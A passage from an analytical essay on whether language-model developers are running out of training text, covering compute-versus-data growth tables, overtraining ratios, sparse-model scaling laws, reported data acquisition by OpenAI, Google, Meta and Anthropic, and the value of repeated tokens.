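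Growth in compute lowers this threshold quickly. Kim and colleagues estimate that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3% a year. The table applies those rates to a developer that starts with the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and the whole effective stock of 300 trillion tokens.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective stock (trillion tokens) | Tokens per parameter above which text runs short |
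|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 300 | 14,200 |
| 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 309 | 3,770 |
| 2026 | 6.1 × 10^26 | 318 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 328 | 265 |
| 2028 | 9.7 × 10^27 | 338 | 70 |
| 2029 | 3.9 × 10^28 | 348 | 19 |

In 2024 this developer could have trained its largest model at almost any ratio then in use. It would run short of text by 2028 if it kept to 214 tokens per parameter, and by 2029 if it used the Chinchilla ratio. These dates assume constant growth rates and access to the whole stock, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The threshold falls by a factor of almost four each year, so a large surplus can disappear within a few years.

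Expecting a shortage later would also not have led developers to use less text in 2024, because training on text leaves just as much for the next model. An oil producer that expects higher prices can leave its oil in the ground, so an expected shortage of oil tends to raise the price today. A developer certain of hitting the data wall in 2028 would have had the same reasons to overtrain in 2024 as one that thought text would never run out. Its choice of ratio is therefore evidence about its needs at the time, but almost no evidence about how much text it expected to find later.

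A shortage of text would show up in developers' choices only once it affected the runs they were planning. The ratio of tokens to parameters in their flagship models would then fall as training compute rose. A drop in expected demand for inference could also lower that ratio, so attributing the fall to a shortage would require other evidence, such as a sharp rise in spending on data.

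## The view that good text was already scarce

Developers were already putting a lot of money and effort into data as they raised their ratios of tokens to parameters. On this view, they had as many ordinary web pages as they could use but too few books, edited articles and records of conversation. They could still overtrain on the web pages, and would pay or take legal risks to get the scarcer text.

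### How OpenAI, Google and Meta looked for text

*How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for AI* (Metz et al., 2024), a New York Times article, is the best-known account, and it reported that OpenAI had run out of reputable English text by late 2021. Eight people with knowledge of the company said it had used up its supplies, which included computer code, databases of chess moves and school material from Quizlet. Its researchers then built a speech-recognition program, Whisper, and used it to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos, although some employees thought this might break YouTube's rules. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the transcripts.

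At 150 words a minute, a million hours of speech comes to 9 billion words, or about 11 billion tokens, which is under 4% of the 300 billion tokens OpenAI had used for GPT-3. So OpenAI probably wanted the transcripts more because they were conversation than for their volume.

Google also transcribed YouTube videos, according to five people who spoke to Metz and his colleagues. In July 2023 it broadened its privacy policy, partly so that its AI products could draw on public Google Docs and restaurant reviews. Google told the newspaper that the change had not led it to train on new types of data, so the policy change is evidence only that Google was interested in such data.

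The evidence on Meta comes from recordings of internal meetings in early 2023. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, told executives that his team had used almost every English-language book, essay, poem and news article on the internet. Another executive, Nick Grudin, said the only thing keeping Meta from matching ChatGPT was "literally just data volume". Managers discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster, or paying $10 a book for the rights to new titles.

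At about the time of these meetings, Meta was overtraining while its executives thought the company was short of text. Llama 2 7B, which it released in July 2023, was trained on 286 tokens per parameter, or 14 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Grudin's word "volume" is harder to accept literally. About two-thirds of Llama 2's training data, or roughly 1.3 trillion tokens, came from Common Crawl. Researchers at the chip maker Nvidia later extracted 4.4 trillion distinct English tokens from the same archive, and Meta had 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 about a year after the meetings. The web still held plenty of text that Meta hadn't used in early 2023, so the company probably lacked good text, or the means of finding it.

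### Books

Two copyright cases provided more reliable evidence, because the companies had to hand over internal documents. The two-thirds figure for Common Crawl comes from the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) in one of them, a suit that thirteen authors brought against Meta in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The court found that Meta "especially needed books". Books are generally well written and keep to one subject and style for hundreds of pages, which helps a model learn to handle long texts. A Meta employee wrote that it was "really important for us to get books data ASAP".

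Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Licensing proved difficult because individual authors usually held the rights, some publishers didn't reply, and only one named a price. Meta had already downloaded Library Genesis, a large collection of pirated books, in October 2022 to see whether books were worth having as training data. In spring 2023, after the question went to Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated books. It downloaded another compilation of pirate libraries in early 2024.

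Anthropic went further, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). It downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

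More documents from this case became public in January 2026. In one, Anthropic called the scheme "Project Panama" and wrote that it did not want its work on it to become known, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026). *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that the aim was to teach the model "how to write well". These are the most recent disclosures, but they concern a project that Anthropic stepped up in early 2024, so they are weak evidence about the supply of text in 2026.

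All this effort went into a fairly small amount of text. If the average book has 100,000 tokens, seven million copies contain 0.7 trillion tokens before deduplication. That is less than 5% of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Developers wanted books because they thought a token from a book was worth more than a token from a web page.

### What laboratory staff said about a limit

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the usable data on the internet, "That will run out". He also expected AI models to write good training text themselves before the shortage became a problem.

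Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, put it more strongly in a December 2024 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. He argued that pretraining in its current form will end because computing power keeps growing while data does not: "we have but one internet" (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached "peak data". But he was talking mainly about the future. According to the press report that Low (2024) reposted, he thought existing data could still take AI further, so his warning is consistent with text still being plentiful in 2024.

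OpenAI's team came closest to saying that data was already a limit. In April 2025, several of its members discussed how they had trained GPT-4.5, then the company's largest model. In extracts on the web page *GPT-4.5*, one of them said that the company had been "largely just in a compute-constrained environment" up to and including GPT-4, but was "much more data bound" from GPT-4.5 on, at least "for some aspects of the data". *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's machine-made summary of the conversation, quotes a speaker who expected progress to come from many small gains in how much a model learns from the same data, "10% here, 20% there".

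This is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's account. If OpenAI had exhausted its text by late 2021, data should have been holding back GPT-4, yet the team remembered compute as the main limit in those years. Both can be true if OpenAI had run out of its preferred sources and used more ordinary text instead, while its chips still determined how large a model it could train. The team's account of what limited the models deserves more weight, because the speakers had trained them. They dated the shift from compute to data as the main limit to GPT-4.5, after other developers had spent two years raising their ratios of tokens to parameters.

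Even then, data wasn't the only reason to hold back on pretraining. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, noted that the company's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4.5 on most problems. In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), he concluded that pretraining was no longer the best place to spend compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives an example in round numbers, in which newer post-training methods let a model with $20 million of pretraining reach a level that had previously taken $200 million. A developer would have switched for that reason however much text it had.

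### Nemotron-CC and the thin supply of good web text

The amount of good text on the web depends on how strict the filter is. Su, Kong and colleagues at Nvidia studied this in *Nemotron-CC* (2024) because the best open datasets of the time were too small for long training runs. Two of these, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, use classifiers to select informative pages and discard about 90% of the crawl. Most of what remains is near-duplicates. DCLM has 3.8 trillion tokens, but only about 1 trillion are unique, so a run as long as Llama 3's would go through the same text about 15 times.

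The Nvidia team tried to recover good text that other pipelines had lost. It changed the program that extracts text from web pages, and this yielded 28.6% more high-quality tokens on a sample of the crawl. It stopped applying simple rule-based filters to pages its classifiers rated as high quality, because those filters had been removing about 18% of the high-quality text. Each existing classifier found only around 10% of the good text, so the team combined three and gave each page the highest of the three scores. Applied to 99 snapshots of Common Crawl from 2013 to 2024, these steps produced 4.4 trillion unique English tokens. The team added 1.9 trillion tokens that a language model generated by rephrasing some of the pages.

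Su and colleagues then trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, taking 73% of the text from the dataset under test. The model trained on the full dataset scored 53.0% on MMLU, about the same as the 53.4% for DCLM, but the full dataset has more than four times as many unique tokens. Part of the apparent shortage therefore came from wasteful filtering. Training on a subset of only the best pages, plus questions and answers written from them, raised the score to 59.0%. That subset has 1.1 trillion tokens, 0.6 trillion of them original. A developer training on 15 trillion has to mix in much worse text, and the six-point gap is a rough estimate of how much that lowers the score.

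In a final test, the team trained a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens. Of these, 7.2 trillion came from its own dataset, which holds only 6.3 trillion, so the team must have repeated some of the text. The model scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the average difference across ten tests was only half a point.

These yields also suggest some caution about the effective stock. At about 2,000 tokens a page, the 75 billion addresses in Common Crawl would hold 150 trillion tokens, roughly 68 trillion of them English. Nvidia's team kept 6.5% of those English tokens and rated only 0.55 trillion as high quality. Villalobos and colleagues had assumed that 10 to 40% of web text was good enough. The comparison points to the lower end of their range, at least for English, but it is loose because Nvidia's figure excludes near-duplicates and clutter such as menus,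 both of which may inflate the count per page.

### Why did small models get no more text than large ones?

Vladimir Nesov described a puzzle in the blog post *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024). Small models take so little compute to train that developers could train them on enormous amounts of text. "For some reason", he wrote, the small models with published figures had not been trained on much more text than the large ones.

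Llama 3 is the obvious case. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text would have taken

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

which is 19% of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta spent on the 405-billion-parameter model. Doubling the text would have brought the small model's share to less than 4%. If Meta had plenty of text, why did it stop at 15 trillion tokens?

A limited corpus would support the scarcity view, but it is only a partial explanation, because Meta could have repeated its text. Google's Gemma 3 family is even harder to explain this way. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion fewer tokens than the largest one. Training the smaller model on those extra tokens would have taken about 3% of the largest model's training compute and required no new text.

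Shrinking gains from extra text explain more. The table uses the corrected Chinchilla law to estimate what extra text would have done for Llama 3 8B, assuming all of it was fresh. The fifth column gives the size of a model that would reach the same loss on the original 15 trillion tokens. The last column shows how many tokens the 8-billion-parameter model would have to serve before the compute it saved on inference, compared with that larger model, offset the extra compute used in training.

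| Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the 405B model's compute | Predicted loss (nats) | Equivalent size at 15 trillion tokens | Tokens served to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.9% | 2.022 | 8 billion | – |
| 30 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 | 3.8% | 2.015 | 9.0 billion | 310 trillion |
| 60 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 | 7.6% | 2.010 | 9.9 billion | 510 trillion |
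| 150 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | 19% | 2.004 | 11.0 billion | 1,050 trillion |

Training on ten times the text would have made the model about as good as one with 11 billion parameters. At a trillion tokens served a day, using it instead of the larger model would take almost three years to save as much compute as the extra training used. The gain may well be smaller, because scaling laws fitted at ordinary ratios of text to parameters tend to overestimate the benefit of more text at extreme ratios.

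This doesn't fully resolve the puzzle, because the table counts operations, and an operation can cost up to 50 times as much when a model is writing answers as it does in training. At that extreme, the break-even point for 150 trillion tokens falls to about 21 trillion tokens served, or three weeks at a trillion a day. Using the same compute on the flagship, an extra 17%, would have lowered its loss by only about 0.002 nats, compared with 0.018 for the small model. A developer with very heavy demand, or one that needed a model of exactly this size, might reasonably have kept training.

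It would also have needed the time. Developers usually plan the learning rate for a run of fixed length, so continuing to train a finished model loses some efficiency. A small model is also hard to spread over a large cluster, because it has to process each batch of text and update its parameters before starting the next, and it learns less from each token when the batches are enormous. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* mentions this problem in a footnote. Zuckerberg said Meta ended the 70-billion-parameter run because it wanted the chips for Llama 4, which is also a scheduling reason, but Meta has given no such explanation for the smaller model.

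Nesov himself pointed to distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's predictions, as Meta later did with Muse Glimmer. In Google's Gemma 2, this seemed to give similar performance with half as many tokens. Distillation can't explain the original Llama 3 8B, because Meta released that model while the 405-billion-parameter one was still training. It also takes a lot of compute. Running the finished 405-billion-parameter model once over 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than training the small model on ten times the text, so distillation from the largest model makes sense mainly when that compute is spread over several small models.

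Of these explanations, shrinking gains fit the most cases. Time and chips also help explain Llama 3's token count, and distillation helps explain those of some later models. The equal token counts are therefore weak evidence of scarcity.

### Paying for better text

The search for books and transcripts is better evidence, but a developer may pay for good text even when it has more ordinary text than it can use. Suppose training on one token from a book improves a model with N parameters as much as training on m tokens from the web. Each book token then saves (m − 1) × 6N operations, and the developer should be willing to pay up to the cost of that compute, even if web text is free and unlimited.

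The $10 a book that Meta's managers discussed gives a rough test. If a dollar buys 10^18 training operations, one pass through a book of 100,000 tokens costs about 24 cents for a model with 405 billion parameters. Paying $10 for a single run is worthwhile only if m is about 43. If Meta used the book in five such runs, m would need to be only about 9. A value of 9 is not absurd for carefully edited writing, though nobody has measured it, and the calculation ignores anything books teach that no amount of web text could. So $10 a book could be an ordinary investment in quality, even if it looks like a sign of desperation. Meta never paid it, because it found the books for free.

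Anthropic's conduct fits this reading fairly well. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had become convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a leading model. It could have done without them by spending more on staff writers, engineers to improve bad examples, and further rounds of training. It also selected only a fraction of its scanned books for each of two models it trained. A company that leaves most of its best text out of a training run has enough tokens, although it may still want a wider choice of text.

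Rivalry also makes developers willing to do more to get text. Grudin complained that Meta's models were worse than ChatGPT. Text that rivals lacked, or had already used, would have been worth pursuing no matter how many web pages Meta had. OpenAI's transcripts would likewise have been worth making no matter how many web pages OpenAI had.

The reply doesn't apply to the GPT-4.5 team's remark, which was about what limited the model, not what the company would have liked to own. But the speaker was describing only some aspects of the data, and OpenAI has not published how many parameters GPT-4.5 has or how many tokens it was trained on, so outsiders can't check whether the shortage changed the ratio between them.

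## Were the largest training runs overtrained?

Overtraining brings the data wall forward only if developers apply it to their largest runs. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers usually overtrain less near the compute frontier, where it costs more. The Llama 3 family fits this pattern. From the smallest model to the largest, its training data exceeded the Chinchilla ratio by factors of 94, 11 and 1.9.

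Under the corrected Chinchilla law, halving the size of a compute-optimal model while keeping the same loss would add about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. That is nearly twice the compute Meta used to train the 70-billion-parameter model. A developer can accept the same percentage increase much more easily on a small model.

Some evidence does suggest that the largest training runs were overtrained. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated the size of closed models from their speed and price. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second at $10 per million tokens, while the original GPT-4 cost $60 per million. He concluded that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, though he thought the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two.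 One reason he gave for the smaller sizes was overtraining to meet rising demand.

If GPT-4o was a dense model of that size and its training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a common estimate for GPT-4, it was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, or 83 per parameter, for an overtraining factor of about four. But Erdil also thought that both models were probably distilled from larger ones, in which case their training runs may not have been their developers' largest. He expected most of the next generation to have more parameters than GPT-4.

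### The best ratio at large scale

All these factors take 20 tokens per parameter as the optimum, a figure that rests on much smaller runs. Suppose the best number of training tokens grows with compute as C^b. The best model size then grows as C^(1 − b), and the best ratio as

D/N ∝ C^(2b − 1)

If b is 0.50, the ratio is the same at every scale. If b is 0.53, the ratio rises by about a third with each hundredfold increase in compute, and if b is 0.47, it falls by about a quarter. In *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, Nesov compared several developers' estimates and extrapolated them to roughly the compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

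| Source of the fit | Largest run in the fit (FLOP) | Exponent b | Best ratio near 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 × 10^20 | 0.47 | 12 |
| Chinchilla, with equal growth | 3 × 10^21 | 0.50 | 20 |
| Meta | 1 × 10^22 | 0.53 | 41 |
| Imbue | 3 × 10^21 | 0.59 | 154 |

Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 38.5 tokens per parameter. This is slightly below the optimum of 41 under Meta's own scaling law, so the model was not overtrained by that standard, but it is more than three times the optimal ratio implied by DeepSeek's exponent.

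The four fits roughly agree near 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the scale of many of the experiments, but they diverge when extrapolated to more than 10,000 times that compute. Even the Chinchilla team's methods gave exponents from 0.50 to 0.54 for how training tokens should grow with compute, and 0.54 would put the best ratio at about 40 tokens per parameter for a run of GPT-4's size.

Data quality may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a 2025 study of sparse models by Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple, DeepSeek's team found that better data justifies devoting a larger share of compute to model size. The kind of text may matter too, since DeepMind also got 0.47 when it repeated its experiment on code. The best ratio may therefore differ from one body of text to another.

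Developers lose little quality by getting the ratio of training tokens to parameters wrong. At the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the corrected law of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts losses within 0.001 nats of each other for ratios of 12, 20 and 41. But the text required rises from 8.7 trillion tokens at the lowest ratio to 16.1 trillion at the highest. Two developers could therefore train equally good models on very different amounts of text, and neither would have overtrained in a sense that affects quality.

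### Why sparse models use more text

These estimates are for dense models, but most large open models since late 2024 are sparse. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) estimated from charts by Abnar and colleagues that the optimal number of tokens per active parameter is about three times the dense figure when one expert in eight is active, and six times when one in 32 is.

The Apple team trained models at five compute budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, with between 0 and 98% of the experts inactive. At each budget and level of sparsity, they varied the model's size to find the lowest loss. As sparsity increased, the best total size rose and the best active size fell. Inactive parameters let a model store more without adding to the compute per token, so a developer can shrink the active part and use the saved compute to train on more text.

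For a fixed amount of compute C, the ratio is C/(6N²), where N is the number of active parameters. Raising the ratio sixfold means dividing the number of active parameters by 2.4 and training on 2.4 times as much text. Because N is squared, a 10% error in reading the active size off a chart causes an error of about 20% in the ratio. The team trained no models with exactly one expert in eight or one in 32 active, so Nesov's figures lie between measured points.

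Abnar and colleagues also fitted a loss law to their runs:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

Here N is the total number of parameters and S is the share of inactive experts. If we treat 1 − S as the active share of parameters, we can solve this law for the best ratio at each level of sparsity.

In a newer study, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) trained sparse models at Amazon with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. Their scaling law has a similar form but also includes the width of the experts. The table compares the best ratio under each estimate, expressed as a multiple of the dense optimum.

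| Estimate | One in 8 active | One in 32 active |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov's reading of the Apple charts | 3 | 6 |
| Apple law at 3 × 10^19 FLOP | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Apple law at 10^21 FLOP | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Amazon law at 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, full-width experts | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Amazon law at 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, quarter-width experts | 3.6 | 7.9 |

All the estimates agree on the direction, and Nesov's multipliers fall within their range. The estimates are not strictly comparable, because the Apple law counts inactive experts while the Amazon law counts inactive parameters. The Amazon curves also start with half the parameters active, so their dense baseline is an extrapolation.

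It is unclear whether the effect lasts as compute grows. In the Apple law, it comes almost entirely from the term a/N^α, which shrinks as models get larger, so the multiplier shrinks too. But according to the paper's discussion of its results, the best active size falls faster with sparsity at larger budgets. The charts may be a better guide than the law, which was much less accurate for the sparsest models, which the team held out of the fit, than for the others.

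### How overtrained were the large sparse models?

Nesov multiplied Meta's dense optimum of about 40 by six to get an optimum of 240 tokens per active parameter for a model like DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 was trained at a ratio of 400, so by this measure it was overtrained by a factor of about 1.7, not 20. The table applies the same optimum to other large sparse models, along with a lower one of 84, based on the Apple law's multiplier of 2.1.

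| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Factor if the optimum is 20 | Factor if it is 84 | Factor if it is 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 20 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,290 | 65 | 15 | 5.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 484 | 24 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | 713 | 36 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 673 | 34 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| A.X K2 | 248 | 12 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

These models have between one in 18 and one in 33 of their parameters active, so a single optimal ratio for all of them is only approximate. But if that ratio is about 240, most of their apparent overtraining disappears, and SK Telecom's A.X K2 would be almost exactly compute-optimal. The high ratios would also be weaker evidence that developers had text to spare, because developers would have used much of the text to reach the lowest loss for their compute, and less of it to make inference cheaper.

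None of the six was among the largest runs by compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest of them, used about 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. If developers overtrain less near the frontier, the biggest closed models probably have lower overtraining factors than these six.

### A sparse run that would need 400 trillion tokens

For the wall, it makes no difference whether a ratio of 240 counts as overtraining. Nesov worked out what it would mean for a data centre that the developer Crusoe was building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. He expected it to hold 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, with a combined peak of about 1.1 × 10^21 operations a second. At 40% utilisation for three and a half months, that gives 4 × 10^27 FLOP. At 240 tokens per active parameter, a run of that size needs

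D = √(240 × 4 × 10^27 / 6) = 400 trillion tokens

and has about 1.7 trillion active parameters. The text required is more than the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, and *Slowdown After 2028* notes that it also exceeds the whole of Common Crawl before any filtering, which it puts at about 240 trillion. With one expert in eight active, the optimum would be about 120, and the run would need 280 trillion.

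On this calculation, the data wall arrives earlier even without overtraining in the strict sense. Raising the ratio from 20 to 240 divides the compute at which data runs out by 12, which brings the wall about a year and a half closer if compute grows fivefold a year. Sparsity accounts for 1.1 years of that, and the higher optimal ratio for dense models accounts for the rest.

The weakest step is Nesov's extrapolation of the multiplier from the largest Apple run, which used 10^21 FLOP, to a run with four million times as much compute. He also kept the dense optimum at 40, although he thought it might rise as developers turned to worse text. The table shows how much the answer depends on the dense exponent when the sparse multiplier is held at six.

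| Exponent b | Best dense ratio at 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Text for a dense run (trillion tokens) | Text for a run with one expert in 32 active (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 9 | 77 | 190 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 115 | 280 |
| 0.53 | 54 | 190 | 465 |
| 0.59 | 350 | 480 | 1,180 |

A sparse run could therefore need anything from under two-thirds of the effective stock to almost four times as much. It would stay within the stock with the exponents of DeepSeek or Chinchilla but exceed it with those of Meta or Imbue.

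The sparse-model laws can't narrow this range. At 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the Apple law puts the optimum at about one token for every ten active parameters, and the Amazon law puts it at about four tokens per active parameter when one in 32 parameters is active. Both ratios are far below any that developers use. Small errors in the exponents grow when the laws are extrapolated this far, so both laws are useful only near the scale of the runs they were fitted to. Nesov's method of taking the level from Meta and only the multiplier from Apple is more sensible, but no experiment supports the product of the two at this scale.

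Hardware also limits how sparse a model can usefully be. The Apple calculations don't account for holding many experts in memory or moving data between chips. Sarkar and colleagues found that, counting only arithmetic, loss kept falling up to the sparsest models in their range. They then repeated the calculation for a fixed cluster of four servers of Nvidia B200 chips running for five days. Models with more than 96% of their parameters inactive used the chips too inefficiently to finish a run of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. The best model for the cluster was less sparse than arithmetic alone implied, and its predicted loss was 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest model's.

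That limit applies to one small cluster. Moonshot and DeepSeek had already trained models with about 97% of their parameters inactive, so activating one in 32 is clearly practical with the right equipment. But developers have other reasons to limit sparsity. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser ones with the same pretraining loss. They also found that when memory caps the total number of parameters, the best level of sparsity generally falls as compute rises. (One line in the paper's discussion contradicts this, but two other passages support it.) A developer with more compute and a fixed limit on model size would then activate a larger share of its parameters and need less text than Nesov's figure.

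Sparse models also need no more text for a given level of quality. By the Apple law, a model with one expert in 32 active needs about a ninth of the compute and three-quarters of the text to match the loss of a compute-optimal dense model trained with 10^21 FLOP. Developers need more text only when they use the saved compute to train a better model. If they keep using all the compute they can get, they will therefore reach the data wall sooner with sparse models, but the model that reaches it should be better than a dense one trained on the same text.

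### What happened to the 2025 and 2027 dates

To get the 2025 date, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers would already be overtraining by a factor of about 100 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's largest run of 2024 used close to that much compute and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Overtraining by a factor of 100, or 2,000 tokens per parameter, would have required about 113 trillion.

Compute reached, or came close to, the level the scenario required. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 each took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly twice that if the developers used a faster, lower-precision number format. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, such runs would have needed between 320 and 450 trillion tokens. The largest training sets that developers disclosed in 2025 were 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

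Llama 4 Scout had an overtraining factor above 100, relative to 20 tokens per parameter. But because it has only 17 billion active parameters, its training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the compute at which a model overtrained by that factor would exhaust the data stock. Among models with published figures, only those with few active parameters have reached a factor of 100.

The two closed models could in principle be different, since xAI and OpenAI haven't published their token counts. The table shows what a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would look like with different amounts of text.

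| Tokens seen | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 40 trillion | 1.25 trillion | 32 |
| 100 trillion | 500 billion | 200 |
| 200 trillion | 250 billion | 800 |
| 316 trillion | 158 billion | 2,000 |

If the developers had no more text than Meta used for Scout and trained on it once, they used about 32 tokens per active parameter. If Nesov's optimum is right, that would be moderate overtraining for a dense model and severe undertraining for a sparse one. The 2025 scenario requires a model with only about 160 billion active parameters and eight times as many tokens as any disclosed run. Such a small active size seems unlikely for GPT-4.5, which was OpenAI's largest model at the time, although a sparse model can have few active parameters even if its total size is very large. The 2025 date was almost certainly wrong, because the largest runs did not have the assumed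 ratio.

The scenario of fivefold overtraining is harder to judge. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that frontier models would be overtrained by this factor from 2025 on, which means 100 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have needed only 71 trillion tokens, which a closed developer could have collected without outsiders knowing. Using a whole stock of 300 to 400 trillion tokens would take between 5.4 × 10^27 and 9.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

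Nesov's figure for the Abilene site is not far below this range. At 100 tokens per parameter, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need about 260 trillion tokens, so overtraining by a factor of five could plausibly exhaust the stock in 2027. But his figure is for what the chips could do. OpenAI has not reported a run of that size, and it may have divided the chips between training, experiments and inference.

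The disclosures of 2026 show no sign of such a run. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion, both fewer than Meta had used for Scout a year earlier. However, these developers had much less compute than the leading American laboratories, so the closed models could have used more tokens.

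## Can developers manage with less new text?

Overtraining brings the data wall closer only if the extra training tokens are new text. Developers could instead repeat text they already have or use a model to rewrite it. If they still ran short, they could give up the high ratio of tokens to parameters and train a larger model on the same text. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than a flagship.

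### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained on 178 billion tokens for one epoch. A 4.2-billion-parameter model's scores on 19 language tasks also held up for about four epochs and then began to fall.

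To describe the decline, the team replaced the token count D in the Chinchilla law with an effective count:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions (epochs minus one), and R* is a fitted constant. The formula assumes that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. A fit to 182 runs put R* at about 15.4, which gives the following values.

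| Epochs | Effective tokens for each unique token | Value of the last epoch relative to new text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 66% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| No limit | 16.4 | 0% |

The lower rows are probably too optimistic, because the formula lets extra epochs become worthless but not harmful. In the experiments, too many epochs eventually raised the loss. When fitting the formula, the team excluded the runs where it could identify this rise, and the formula still underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 epochs. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, the model did best at eight epochs and then got worse.

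Muennighoff and colleagues also found that replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not hurt performance on their language tasks. They therefore suggested doubling a corpus with code and then repeating it four times, which would give eight times as many useful tokens. Developers now train on a lot of code, so they have probably already used much of that extra supply. In another test, the team kept only the quarter of a corpus that a language model found most predictable and trained on it almost twice. This worked well, which suggests that repeating good text can be better than adding poor text.

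### Does repetition change the best ratio?

A developer that repeats its text also has to decide how large a model to train on it. Muennighoff and colleagues gave surplus parameters, meaning those beyond the compute-optimal size for a single pass, the same kind of discount as repeated tokens, because a model much too large for its text has little left to learn from it. The fitted constant for parameters was 5.3, so surplus parameters lose value about three times as fast as repeated tokens.

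At six epochs and six times the single-pass model size, these constants imply that another repeated token is worth 72% as much as a new one, and another parameter 39% as much as an original one. Raising either the number of tokens or the number of parameters by the same percentage takes the same compute, so adding epochs is the better use of compute.

The team tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The standard Chinchilla split for that compute is a model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for about seven passes through the text. The team's formula gave a model with 27% fewer parameters, trained for almost ten passes. The smaller model reached a lower loss, and it was trained on about 38 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, instead of 20. A shortage of new text can therefore raise the ratio of training tokens to parameters, so a moderately high ratio is even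 weaker evidence that new text is plentiful.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found a small effect in the opposite direction. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on web text, at ratios from 5 to 300 and for 1 to 16 epochs. When they held the amount of unique text fixed, the best ratio was between 16 and 24, compared with about 25 for new text. They reason that repeated tokens are worth less than new ones, so some of the compute should go to parameters instead.

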